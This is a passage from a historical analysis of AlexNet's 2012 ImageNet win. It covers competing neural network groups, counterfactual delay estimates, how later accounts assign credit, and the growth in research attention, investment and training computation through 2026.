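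The kind of picture is a better explanation than the number of categories, which can't be the whole reason because the Chinese test had almost four times as many categories as ImageNet and nearly as many training pictures. A handwritten character is a few strokes on a blank background, and people design traffic signs to be easy to tell apart. CIFAR-10 contains real photographs, with varied backgrounds and objects partly out of view, but they are only 32 pixels wide. A researcher could have accepted all these results and still doubted that neural networks could handle full-sized photographs.

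The Swiss group's proportional cuts in error were about as large as AlexNet's or larger, so by that measure the size of the margin explains very little. In percentage points the group's leads were smaller, at 3 to 7 points compared with almost 10 for AlexNet. On traffic signs, even a linear method that needed little computation got nearly 96% right, so the task may have looked almost solved. Some of the group's gain on CIFAR-10 came from averaging eight networks, since a single network had an error of about 16%.

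Where the Swiss group won its four contests mattered mainly because each contest belonged to a different set of specialists. The contests took place at conferences on document analysis, neural networks, biomedical imaging and pattern recognition. Document researchers took notice. Zhang, Bengio and Liu (2016) recall that every system in the 2010 Chinese handwriting contest used traditional methods, that the Swiss group won the recognition of single characters from images in 2011, and that deep learning gradually came to dominate the contest. Vision researchers made a similar shift after 2012, when a neural network won on a test they already used. Publishing outside the main vision venues was not much of an obstacle, since AlexNet's paper appeared at a machine learning conference.

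The Swiss group also presented a paper on its results at the leading vision conference in the summer of 2012. AlexNet won only a few months later, so nobody can know whether the paper would have changed the field by itself. It might well have persuaded some researchers to try convolutional networks on ImageNet.

### Schmidhuber's claim to priority

Schmidhuber argues that his group's network started the revolution in computer vision and that AlexNet was a "similar" network that arrived later. In his view, the only really important step was using GPUs to speed up known training methods. He says that rectified linear units and dropout, two of AlexNet's main features, helped but weren't required to win vision contests.

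He is right about the order of events. Raschka, in *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?*, also places the Swiss work a year before AlexNet and notes that others had trained convolutional networks on GPUs even earlier. The two groups also used similar methods. Both trained convolutional networks by backpropagation on Nvidia gaming cards, randomly shifted the training images, and averaged the predictions of several networks. The AlexNet paper cites the Swiss work and compares part of its design to it.

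The similarity between AlexNet and the networks from Schmidhuber's group doesn't show that one group took the design from the other. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013*, Schmidhuber writes that groups at Toronto, Stanford and Google adopted his group's networks. But the same timeline traces the basic design to Kunihiko Fukushima's work in 1979 and LeCun's in 1989, and both groups could have started from there. Krizhevsky also wrote his own GPU code.

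AlexNet's main advance was its scale. Going by Cireşan and colleagues' published layer sizes, their traffic-sign network had about 1.5 million weights and their Chinese-character network about 3.5 million, while AlexNet had 60 million. AlexNet's input images also had about 22 times as many pixels as theirs. The Toronto team needed dropout to limit overfitting in a network that large.

Schmidhuber's remark about dropout and rectified linear units is true of the contests his group won, since the group used neither, but it is much less certain for ImageNet. The obvious test would have been to train a network of AlexNet's size on the ImageNet contest's pictures with the older kind of unit and no dropout, but neither his group nor AlexNet's reported doing this.

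A lack of computing power doesn't seem to have held the Swiss group back. The group trained 35 networks to read MNIST digits, at almost 14 hours each, or about 20 days of GPU time. The Toronto team needed 10 to 12 days of GPU time to train a single AlexNet network that could recognise 1,000 kinds of object, though AlexNet might not have fitted on the Swiss group's cards without changes. It is fair to credit the Swiss group with first showing that the method won contests, and the Toronto group with making it work on the problem that vision researchers cared about most.

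### Google's result on a larger ImageNet task

Google's researchers instead took the very large network that had learned to detect cats from YouTube images and trained it further on labelled ImageNet pictures. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011), presented at a machine learning conference in June 2012, reports that the network's top guess was right for 15.8% of pictures in a task with about 22,000 categories, where random guessing would be right less than 0.005% of the time. The team called its result a 70% improvement on the best previous one it knew of, which implies that the earlier figure was about 9.3%.

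A neural network had already beaten the previous best result on ImageNet images a few months before AlexNet. It improved less on a smaller version of the task, with about 10,000 categories. There it classified 19.2% of images correctly, a 15% relative improvement over the previous best of about 16.7%. Without unsupervised pre-training, its accuracy fell to 16.1%, slightly below the previous best.

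Google was still well behind Toronto. The AlexNet paper reports that a slightly enlarged AlexNet got 32.6% right on the same 2009 version of ImageNet. By then the best published result from any other group was 21.9%, so Google's network no longer held the record either. Google had far more computing power than a university and was clearly willing to use it on neural networks, but its researchers were using a less effective method. They might have switched fairly soon, because pre-training added only 2.2 percentage points on the larger task, which had more labelled pictures, compared with 3.1 on the smaller one. Or they might have spent another year or two making the unsupervised part bigger.

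### Estimating the delays

This section estimates how much later a neural network would have clearly beaten hand-designed features on a large test of photographs that vision researchers accepted, if a particular team, dataset or machine had been absent. The delays are judgements, and someone with the same evidence could reasonably halve or double them.

| What is missing | Best guess for the delay | Plausible range | Delay to speech recognition |
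|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 year | a few months to 3 years | almost none |
| ImageNet | 3 years | 1 to 6 years | almost none |
| Cheap GPUs that can run general programs | 5 years | 2 to 10 years | probably several years |

The main reason to expect a short delay without AlexNet is that several groups had most of what they needed. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review co-written by Bengio, cites four papers from 2010 to 2012 that report training deep networks successfully from labelled examples alone. The papers came from the Swiss group, Bengio's own group, Microsoft's speech researchers and the Toronto team. The review asks why nobody had discovered this earlier. Dropout had been public since July 2012, the necessary graphics cards were on sale, and the next ImageNet contest was a year away.

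There are also reasons to expect a longer wait. No other neural network finished near the top in 2012. The Swiss group had moved on to medical images, and the Bonn group had announced an experiment close to AlexNet's in 2009 but didn't get the result first. The ImageNet contests after 2012 don't help much in estimating the wait, because later teams could copy AlexNet. The first win might also have been smaller. If a neural network had beaten the older methods by three points in 2013 and by another five in 2014, vision researchers would probably have changed their methods more gradually, and fewer people would now describe the change as a sudden break.

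A one-year delay is consistent with AI Impacts' estimate that AlexNet was worth three to six years of earlier progress. The estimate compares AlexNet with the pace of the older methods, while the counterfactual delay depends on how soon another neural network would have replaced them. Another team could have been only months behind AlexNet even if AlexNet was years ahead of the old trend.

The delay would have been longer if Hinton's whole group had been missing, not just its ImageNet entry. The group had also produced the 2009 speech result and dropout, and Dahl had taken its methods to Microsoft. A delay of two or three years seems a reasonable guess for image recognition, and speech recognition would have been delayed somewhat too.

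Without Li's ImageNet dataset, someone else would have had to collect about a million labelled photographs. Her team had needed about two years, and most of her colleagues hadn't thought it worth doing. By 2011 the results in speech and Chinese handwriting would have given other people a reason to try. They could also have built on smaller collections such as LabelMe, a public set of more than 175,000 photographs that anyone could label online. Uetz and Behnke took their pictures from LabelMe and expected it to keep growing.

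A large technology company might have produced a similar result sooner using its own photographs. But other researchers could not have checked that result and would have found it easier to dismiss, so a delay of three years seems more likely than a delay of one. Work on speech recognition and Chinese handwriting used other data and would have continued much as it did.

Cheap GPUs made it practical to train large neural networks. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that without a GPU, their networks for recognizing Chinese characters would have taken more than a year to train instead of a few days, and AlexNet would probably have taken even longer. At those speeds, the university groups that had most of the right ideas could have tried only a few designs.

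A single ordinary processor would have needed a decade or more to catch up, but the delay would still have been shorter than that because a rich company could have used thousands of processors at once. Google trained its cat-detecting network this way, although the Swiss researchers thought that delays in moving data between processors made it impractical. Google could perhaps have matched AlexNet by 2014 or 2015 if its researchers had chosen the right design. But they would have had far fewer outside experiments to learn from, and other groups could not have repeated the work cheaply. The speech researchers at Toronto and Microsoft also relied on GPUs, so companies would have had less early evidence that large neural networks were worth paying for.

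## Was it an overnight success?

AlexNet was an overnight success only to people who had not been following neural networks. According to MIT Technology Review, AI "seemed to wake up overnight" to the outside world, but Hinton had been waiting since 1986 for computers fast enough to show what backpropagation could do. Many later accounts give only one of these views. Some start with AlexNet's win, while others start in the 1940s or 1950s and make it look like the next step in a steady advance. Newspaper readers in 2012 got neither view, because the front-page article on deep learning that November did not mention AlexNet.

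### The coverage in November 2012

*Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (Markoff, 2012) ran in The New York Times six weeks after the workshop in Florence. Markoff reported startling gains in computer vision, speech recognition and drug research. His main example was the Merck drug contest, which Hinton's students had entered at the last minute. He also described the Swiss group's traffic-sign program, Google's cat-detecting network and a lecture in Tianjin by Microsoft's Rick Rashid. As Rashid spoke, a program displayed his words in English, translated each sentence into Chinese and read the translation aloud in a simulation of his voice. Markoff did not mention the ImageNet challenge, Krizhevsky or Sutskever.

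Google's network was the only program in the article that dealt with ordinary photographs of all kinds. Hinton's own students had overtaken it, but Markoff did not mention this, and his reason is unclear. He may not have heard about the contest, or he may have thought that a program speaking Chinese would interest readers more than a lower error rate.

In other ways his article was broader than much of what was written later. Markoff traced neural networks back to the 1950s, gave the speech results plenty of space, and warned that AI had a history of misplaced enthusiasm. But one of his sources was already simplifying the history. Anthony Goldbloom, who ran Kaggle, the company that organised the Merck contest, told him it was the first time deep learning had won. Goldbloom presumably meant contests on Kaggle, since the article also described the Swiss group's win of the year before.

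Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, wrote about deep learning for The New Yorker that same month. In his 2018 paper *Deep Learning*, he recalled that at the start of the revival he had expected the field to hit a wall, and he thought it might now be approaching one. Neural networks have since taken over nearly every language task. The paper's account of 2012 is close to the short version, though Marcus notes that other labs were doing similar work. He writes that "virtually everything changed" that year with papers such as AlexNet's, and that deep learning was on the front page of the Times by the end of the year. A reader would assume from this that AlexNet was the reason for the coverage.

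### Who gets the credit in later accounts

Later writers disagree mostly about whom to include. Bengio told the story in *Springtime for AI*, published in Scientific American in 2016. ACM (2019), a large society of computer scientists, told it when it gave Bengio, Hinton and LeCun the 2018 Turing Award. The Nobel Committee for Physics told it in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), after Hinton shared that prize with the physicist John Hopfield. Understanding AI published its article the same year. Hsu (2025) wrote a history, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, for the Computer History Museum in California, which had just released AlexNet's original code with Google.

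| Account | Earlier decades | Speech results | Rival teams | Dataset builders | Hardware | AlexNet's win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markoff, 2012 | briefly | yes | Swiss group, Google | no | GPUs, no names | no |
| Scientific American, 2016 | yes | products only | no | datasets, no names | GPUs, no names | in the reading list |
| ACM, 2019 | mainly the winners' work | in general terms | no | datasets, no names | GPUs, no names | yes, briefly |
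| Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024 | yes, from 1943 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Understanding AI, 2024 | yes | Hinton's, 2009 | no | Li | Nvidia and its chief executive | yes |
| Hsu, 2025 | yes | briefly | Swiss group | Li | Nvidia and its chief executive | yes |

The most common way to tell the story is through a few stubborn people. Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth* opens with Hinton as a graduate student in 1972, when neural networks were in disrepute. Understanding AI adds Fei-Fei Li and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and calls all three visionaries who pursued unorthodox ideas despite widespread criticism.

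Hinton, Li and Huang did persist, but they weren't pursuing the same idea. By Understanding AI's own account, Li's team was hardly thinking about neural networks when it built ImageNet, and Huang wasn't thinking specifically about AI when he created CUDA. When Hinton asked Nvidia for a free graphics card in 2009, Nvidia refused. Nobody was coordinating their work, and the results weren't combined until the Toronto students did it.

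A reader of the article objected that the conventional wisdom had been right, because the separate pieces didn't work until someone combined them. The objection seems fair for large photographs but is wrong for cheques, which neural networks had been able to read since the 1990s.

### The Turing Award and the Nobel Prize

ACM gave the Turing Award for a body of work and treated the 2012 contest as a small part of it. Its announcement lists nine achievements, three for each winner, and AlexNet is part of one of them. ACM says that Hinton and his students "almost halved" the error rate, though the reduction was closer to 40% relative to the runner-up. ACM also credits LeCun with developing convolutional networks in the 1980s but doesn't mention Fukushima, whose earlier design the Nobel committee identifies as their origin.

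The Nobel committee tells a different history, in which the decisive step came in the 2000s. Its account starts with a 1943 model of a brain cell and moves on to Hopfield's 1982 network, which stores patterns and can restore a damaged one. Hinton and his colleagues turned this into the Boltzmann machine, which learns how likely different patterns are and can produce new ones. The original was too slow to be of much use, but Hinton later found a fast way to train a restricted form, in which each connection links a visible unit, which holds data, to a hidden unit. In 2006 he and his colleagues used a stack of these restricted machines to pre-train a deep network layer by layer. The committee calls this a milestone on the way to deep learning.

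This route leads to the 2009 speech result, where Hinton's group pre-trained its network in this way, but not to AlexNet, which started from random weights. The committee acknowledges that other methods later replaced this kind of pre-training, and it is reasonable for a physics prize to focus on ideas from physics. But the committee's document leaves out the chips and the labelled pictures, which are a large part of why neural networks started winning. The Academy's version for the general public, *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), partly makes up for this by crediting vast amounts of data and an enormous increase in computing power. It compares Hopfield's 1982 network, which had 30 units and fewer than 500 adjustable numbers, with large language models, which can have more than a trillion adjustable numbers.

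According to the University of Toronto's *Neural net behind Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize to be preserved*, AlexNet "led to a Nobel Prize". Hinton has joked to the museum that Sutskever thought they should do it, Krizhevsky made it work and he himself got the prize. The Nobel committee did not include AlexNet in its reasons for the award. AlexNet plausibly still helped indirectly, since the Academy praised Hinton in its press release, *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), for helping to start the "current explosive development" of machine learning. Without that development, a slow learning method from 1985 would probably not have won a Nobel Prize.

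Companies also tend to emphasize their own part in the story. Facebook's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* connects the award to the principle behind deep learning software, including Facebook's own PyTorch, and refers readers to a longer piece on LeCun, who worked there. Google owned AlexNet's code because it had bought the Toronto team's company. In the Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025), Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean calls the work groundbreaking and says Google is delighted to contribute the code. These statements are fair, but neither company had a reason to mention the Swiss group.

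### The museum's history and its copies

Hsu's history, the most complete of the six, describes the work behind the result, which the contest scores can't show. In 2011 Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky already had GPU code for convolutional networks, which he had used on the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures. He extended it to run on multiple GPUs and spent the next year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, until it beat the competition.

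Even the jump itself took about a year. Someone watching the work would have seen the error rate fall gradually, but the contest accepted entries only once a year, so months of improvement appeared as a single step on the chart. The annual schedule doesn't account for the size of that step, because the other teams also had a year and most of them gained much less.

Before AlexNet, the Swiss group had trained a convolutional network on GPUs with nearly as many pictures, all of Chinese characters. AlexNet was the first to do it with large photographs of everyday things. Hsu therefore overstates its novelty when he writes that it brought together deep networks, big datasets and GPUs for the first time, and Li has made much the same claim. Hinton reviewed Hsu's text and Krizhevsky supplied clarifications, so it is a good source on what happened in Toronto but a less independent one on who came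 first.

The story became simpler as others repeated it. Hsu wrote that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet and that almost all did afterwards. In a second article about the release, the University of Toronto changed this to "very few machine learning researchers", which wrongly extended the claim from computer vision to machine learning as a whole. Machine learning conferences were accepting plenty of papers on neural networks by 2011 and 2012, and LeCun, Hinton and Ng ran a summer school on deep learning in 2012, mentioned in IPAM's *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning* (2012).

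The accounts also conflict over how people reacted. Understanding AI writes that the technology world recognised AlexNet's importance immediately, while TechSpot writes that it caused no immediate sensation. Both can be true, since Google bought the team's company within months but the Times had ignored the contest. Hsu says that veteran vision researchers in Florence weren't convinced, while Malik remembers the result impressing everyone there. These two accounts are harder to reconcile, but Malik also remembers arguments about how far the method would go, so both may be describing the same mixed reaction.

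### What Cardon, Cointet and Mazières found

In *Neurons spike back* (2018), the sociologists Cardon, Cointet and Mazières describe the history as a long conflict between two camps. One camp built neural networks. The other, symbolic AI, wrote programs that reasoned with explicit rules and facts, and for decades it mocked the neural network researchers and kept them at a distance. The sociologists collected 106,278 academic publications on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic methods, and compared how many of each were cited over time. They also mapped the 100 most-cited authors in 27,656 publications that mention artificial intelligence. The map linked authors who were cited by the same papers, and it split into two clusters.

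In their view, data and computing power let neural network researchers return to an older project, the adaptive machines of the 1940s and 1950s, and redefine the goals of AI in its terms. Part of what looked like an overnight success was therefore a change in whose work was called AI. The researchers who succeeded in 2012 had often avoided the term, and many who had used it for their own work were not among them. A commenter on Understanding AI's article, who had spent more than 30 years on symbolic methods, admitted that he had never expected "subsymbolic" networks to do more than read characters, and noted that the word "subsymbolic" was itself contemptuous.

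The study is less useful for understanding the ImageNet contest itself. AlexNet's rivals there were support vector machines and hand-designed features, which aren't among the search terms for either camp. Those methods also learned from examples, so they were in some ways closer to neural networks than to symbolic AI. The feud between the camps explains why neural networks had a poor reputation in AI generally, but not why vision researchers, who were already using machine learning, chose a different kind.

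### Was it inevitable?

Edge's *The Neural Net Reloaded* gives the smooth version, in which there was no scientific breakthrough, only raw computing power catching up with decades-old algorithms. Much of this is true, but if computing power had been enough, Google, which had far more of it, should have beaten two students using two gaming cards. The essay also calls the 2012 result a "quantum improvement", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that little was new.

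Bengio's account better conveys how uncertain the field's prospects looked to those working in it. He dates the turn to 2005, when interest in neural networks was at its lowest point in decades. A Canadian research institute, CIFAR, was funding a small programme led by Hinton, and Bengio remembers having difficulty publishing in the area or even persuading graduate students to work in it. The sceptics' main theoretical objection, that training would get stuck in poor solutions, persisted for about three years after AlexNet showed that the approach worked. Bengio wrote in 2016 that researchers had dispelled it only in the past year, by finding that in large enough networks most of those solutions are nearly as good as the best one.

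Accounts give widely different starting dates. Bengio gives 2005, the Nobel committee's popular history gives "around 2010", and Marcus gives 2012. Bengio was dating the new training methods, while Marcus was dating the moment other people noticed.

### Why the telling matters

By 2012, neural networks had been setting records in speech recognition and other fields for three years. Someone who didn't know this would overestimate how suddenly capabilities appear, and might conclude that there is no point in looking for warning signs.

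Most vision researchers carried on as before after the Swiss group's wins and changed course only after AlexNet's win. Someone who knew only the long version of the story would wrongly expect them to have changed their minds gradually as the evidence came in.

Opinion most likely changed so quickly because vision researchers were all watching the same test. Other sceptics probably had the same standard as Malik, whether or not they said so. When many people are waiting for the same evidence, they change their minds at about the same time, even if the technology has been improving for years. How fast opinion changes is therefore weak evidence of how fast the technology improved, and a forecaster needs to track the two separately.

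## What changed after 2012: results, attention or money?

Research attention changed most abruptly. Within a year of AlexNet's win, most ImageNet entries used the same kind of network. The computing power used for training had already started to grow faster around 2010. The investment figures don't go back far enough to show whether spending rose sharply in 2012. Image recognition kept improving quickly, at first because many people were trying a method with plenty of room for improvement, and later also because large companies paid for much more computing.

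### How quickly researchers switched

Of the six teams in the 2012 ImageNet contest, only Toronto's used a deep network. According to the organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the vast majority of entries used one in 2013, and almost all teams did in 2014. The contest also grew, from 21 teams in its first three years combined to 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014.

Other teams caught up with AlexNet quickly. The organisers list 18 teams that classified photographs in 2013. Sixteen of them beat the 2012 runner-up, and nine beat AlexNet's official error rate of 16.4%. The University of Amsterdam's error fell from 29.6% to 14.3% in a year, and Oxford's from 27.0% to 15.2%. Andrew Howard, a consultant who entered alone, was one of the nine, with an error of 13.6%.

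The switch to convolutional networks took longer in a task the organisers added in 2013, which was to find every object from 200 categories in a scene. The winners, also from Amsterdam, still relied mainly on hand-designed colour measurements and used a convolutional network only to adjust the scores.

In *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos studied about 134,000 computer science papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work. They identified papers on deep learning using software that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. These papers made up 3% of the total before 2012 and 15% afterwards. The share rose in almost every branch of computer science, especially computer vision and machine learning.

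This comparison of two long periods can't show that the rise began in 2012 rather than, say, 2010 or 2014. ArXiv was also becoming more popular. If deep learning researchers started using it sooner than other computer scientists, their share would have grown even if nobody had changed subject. That could explain part of a fivefold increase, though probably not most of it. The ImageNet entries are much better evidence of the timing, but they cover only one contest.

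### Acquisitions and hiring

Companies had begun funding neural network research before AlexNet. Microsoft and Google were using neural networks for speech recognition, and Google had trained a network that could detect cats. After AlexNet, companies competed openly for the few people who knew how to train neural networks.

The journalist Cade Metz recounts that the Chinese company Baidu offered Hinton $12 million for his work. Hinton instead auctioned the new company he had formed with his students, running the sale by email from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe. The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, a two-year-old London start-up. Google announced the purchase in March 2013, shortly after giving Hinton's group $600,000 for its research, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013). Google did not disclose the price at the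 time (*Google buys machine learning startup*, 2013), but Understanding AI reports that it was $44 million, almost four times Baidu's offer.

Facebook set up a deep learning group in September 2013 and hired LeCun to run it. By the start of 2014, Amazon had a new research lab with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore, according to the blog Marginally Interesting (2014). In January 2014, Google reportedly paid more than $400 million for DeepMind, which had not yet released a product.

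MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) explains why DeepMind's price was so high. Bengio estimated that there were only about 50 deep learning experts in the world, many of them still students, and that about a dozen worked at DeepMind. He thought these experts were the main reason Google bought the company. On his estimate, Google paid more than $30 million per expert, compared with about $15 million for each member of the Toronto team. These figures are crude, because Google also got DeepMind's other staff and its software for playing video games. But the head of Microsoft Research made a similar point when he said that experts in the field could earn as much as some first-year professional quarterbacks.

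Companies also offered researchers much larger computers. Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, recalled asking Hinton whether he would like to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's". Bengio stayed at his university, but companies had begun to give him grants because they expected to run out of people to hire. He planned to go from four graduate students to 15 that year.

### Did investment take off in 2012?

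The best-known series on AI investment, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), starts in 2013, a year too late to show what happened in 2012. It combines takeovers, minority stakes, private funding and share offerings:

| Year | Global corporate investment in AI |
|---|---|
| 2013 | $14.6 billion |
| 2014 | $19.0 billion |
| 2016 | $33.8 billion |
| 2018 | $79.6 billion |
| 2020 | $221.9 billion |
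| 2021 | $360.7 billion |
| 2023 | $201.0 billion |
| 2024 | $253.0 billion |
| 2025 | $581.7 billion |

Private funding alone came to $344.7 billion in 2025.

*Million-dollar babies* (2016), an article in The Economist, reports that large technology companies spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals in 2015, four times as much as in 2010. That is growth of about 32% a year. The Stanford series, which uses data from the same firm, grew at about the same rate from 2013 to 2016. These figures give no sign of a sudden break in 2012, but the two measures cover different deals, and figures for only 2010 and 2015 can't show whether spending jumped in between.

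The largest increases came much later. Investment more than doubled in 2020, fell in 2022 and 2023, and more than doubled again in 2025. Some of the long-run growth may come from companies that began calling themselves AI companies once the label attracted investors.

### The growth of training computation

Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs while training a program. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated it for 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. The growth rate rose sharply somewhere around 2010. To see whether the exact date mattered, they tried starting the faster period in both 2010 and 2012:

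| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 months | 1.5 times |
| 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 months | 1.5 times |
| 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 months | 4.4 times |
| 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

Choosing 2010 or 2012 as the starting date makes almost no difference, because only seven of the systems come from 2010 and 2011. The researchers saw computation grow faster after the transition, but no jump at the transition itself. They prefer 2010, mainly because large networks, GPU training and record-breaking results all existed before AlexNet, and because speech researchers had been switching to deep learning since 2009. That choice is reasonable, but it rests more on this history than on the computation figures.

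AlexNet was not the largest training run of 2012. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training Google's cat-detecting network, published that July, took about 1.3 times as many operations. Two years earlier, a language program from Johns Hopkins University had used about a ninth as many operations as AlexNet.

A clearer jump in computation came in late 2015. Sevilla and colleagues found that companies then began to train a separate group of very large systems, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. These systems used about a hundred times as much computation as the existing trend would suggest. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that larger budgets made this possible, though they are not confident that the systems form a distinct group. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI had estimated that training computation had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Sevilla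 and colleagues got 3.7 months for roughly the same years, probably because the period ended just after these expensive projects began. Extending that trend into the 2020s would have greatly overestimated growth.

Google's translation system of September 2016 used about 14,000 times as much computation as AlexNet. At the pace before 2010, computation would have grown about fivefold in those four years. The translation system was unusually large for its time, so this comparison exaggerates the general trend.

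The growth has continued. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and the chip performance a dollar buys has risen about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Together these rates multiply to about five, so most of the growth comes from higher spending. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run by mid-2026 was that of Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly a billion times as many as AlexNet's training.

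### Products and the wider economy

Companies soon used neural networks in products. Google put them into voice search on Android phones in the summer of 2012, a few months before AlexNet won and about three years after the first speech result. In May 2013, seven months after the Florence workshop, Google used a network similar to AlexNet to let users of its social network search their own photographs for things like dogs or sunsets. Neural translation reached Google Translate in September 2016, starting with Chinese to English, about two years after researchers had published the first such systems.

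Effects on the economy were much harder to find. Economists expected a technology this widely useful to raise productivity, the value that workers produce per hour, but productivity growth stayed weak through the 2010s. Klinger and colleagues give the usual explanation that businesses first have to reorganise, train people and build the necessary infrastructure. In their example, American factories gained little from electricity until decades after it arrived, when they rearranged their layout around small motors.

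This explanation is plausible but hard to test, since a long delay looks the same as no effect until the delay ends. The statistics may also miss some of the benefit because people pay little or nothing for many AI products. Stanford HAI estimates that the value American consumers get from generative AI, beyond what they pay for it, was $172 billion a year in early 2026. Even if official figures missed all of it, that would be only about half a percent of the American economy.

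A simpler reason for the wait is that the networks of 2012 could do little. Labelling photographs and transcribing speech are a small part of most people's jobs. The productivity gains that Stanford HAI lists come mostly from the language models of the 2020s: 14 to 15% in customer support, 26% in software development and 50% in marketing output. So part of the wait after 2012 was for better technology, which the comparison with electric motors leaves out.

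Both kinds of delay may now be occurring. Generative AI reached 53% of the population in three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and 88% of surveyed organisations use AI in some form. But in almost every area of business, fewer than 10% have deployed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Stanford HAI still describes the evidence on economy-wide productivity as early and mixed.

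### Did the result or the response produce the later gains?

A modest technical lead can turn into a large one if it attracts people and money. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) describes how this happened with deep learning. Once neural networks had succeeded on GPUs, companies invested in them, collected more data and built more computers. The added data and computing power made the networks work better, which justified further investment. Companies also sponsored free software for building neural networks. Each new user gave others a reason to learn the same tools, while researchers with different ideas had to work without such tools.

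The networks that won ImageNet provide a rough test of when the extra resources began to matter. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for training one copy of each. The 2013 estimate is for a closely related network by the winner, Matthew Zeiler, and his colleague Rob Fergus.

| Year | Network | Where researchers developed it | Training computation compared with AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | University of Toronto | 1 |
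| 2013 | Zeiler and Fergus's network | New York University | 1.1 times |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Google | 3 times |
| 2015 | ResNet | Microsoft | 21 times |

The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition fell by 29% in 2013, with hardly any more computation per network. Google had bought Hinton's company only that March, and Facebook's laboratory did not exist for most of the year, so the new money can't have contributed much to that improvement. More people were trying the method, and they could start from AlexNet's published design.

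Howard's results suggest that even a large number of people wasn't essential. Working alone, but with access to other researchers' published work, he cut his error from 13.6% in 2013 to 8.1% in 2014, when Google's winning entry had 6.7%. If one consultant could come that close to Google, much of the progress up to 2014 must have been fairly easy to make once someone had shown which approach to take. That part of the faster pace was due to the 2012 result, or at least to the method behind it.

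By 2015 the response to AlexNet mattered more. Microsoft's winning network used 21 times as much computation as AlexNet, which would have been difficult for most university groups. This fits Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate that extra computation accounted for about a third of the improvement over those years. The rest came from better methods, which also depended partly on the response, because companies were now paying many of the people who invented them.

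Spending would probably have achieved much less without the 2012 result. The number of ImageNet teams had fallen from 11 in 2010 to four in 2011 and recovered only to six in 2012, while the best programs with hand-designed features had stopped improving. Heavy spending on those programs might have gained a few points of accuracy. But some of the response would have come without AlexNet, since training computation was already growing faster and speech researchers were already hiring. AlexNet's clearest effect was on computer vision, which switched to deep learning within about a year. It deserves less credit for the growth in computing and investment after 2015, which later results such as AlphaGo also encouraged.

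### Spending in 2026

Google paid $44 million for Hinton's company at auction. In 2026 Epoch AI described capital spending on AI, mostly for data centres and the chips inside them, as approaching $1 trillion a year. At that rate, companies spend $44 million about every 23 minutes. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing power as 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta expects to have a site with more than twice that capacity by January 2028.

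The leading laboratories may not be able to keep increasing their training computation fivefold a year, because the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. They can outpace chip production for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI expects that within a few years they may hold such a large share that their growth will depend directly on how fast manufacturers can make more.

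## Did the breakthrough change forecasts of human-level AI?

Surveys show no sign that the 2012 breakthrough changed when researchers expected human-level AI, meaning AI that can do what people do across most or all tasks. In small polls before 2012, the typical respondent gave it an even chance of existing by 2040 or 2050. That date was 2040 in a survey that began a month after the ImageNet workshop in Florence, and 2061 in the first large survey, in 2016. The clear shift came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, when the date moved from 2060 to 2047 and ChatGPT was released. But the early polls were so small, and their questions so different, that AlexNet could have moved opinion by ten years or more without the results showing it.

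### Polls before 2012

In March 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the broad abilities of a person. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing a Turing test, which requires conversing well enough to be taken for a human, by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2040. When some participants asked which version of the test was meant, the researchers told them to assume an hour's conversation, because a chatbot might pass as human for five minutes.

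The group was optimistic about how soon human-level AI would arrive, but most of the experts didn't expect an extra $100 billion a year to make much difference, and several thought it would slow the field down (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*). Companies now spend far more than that on AI every year.

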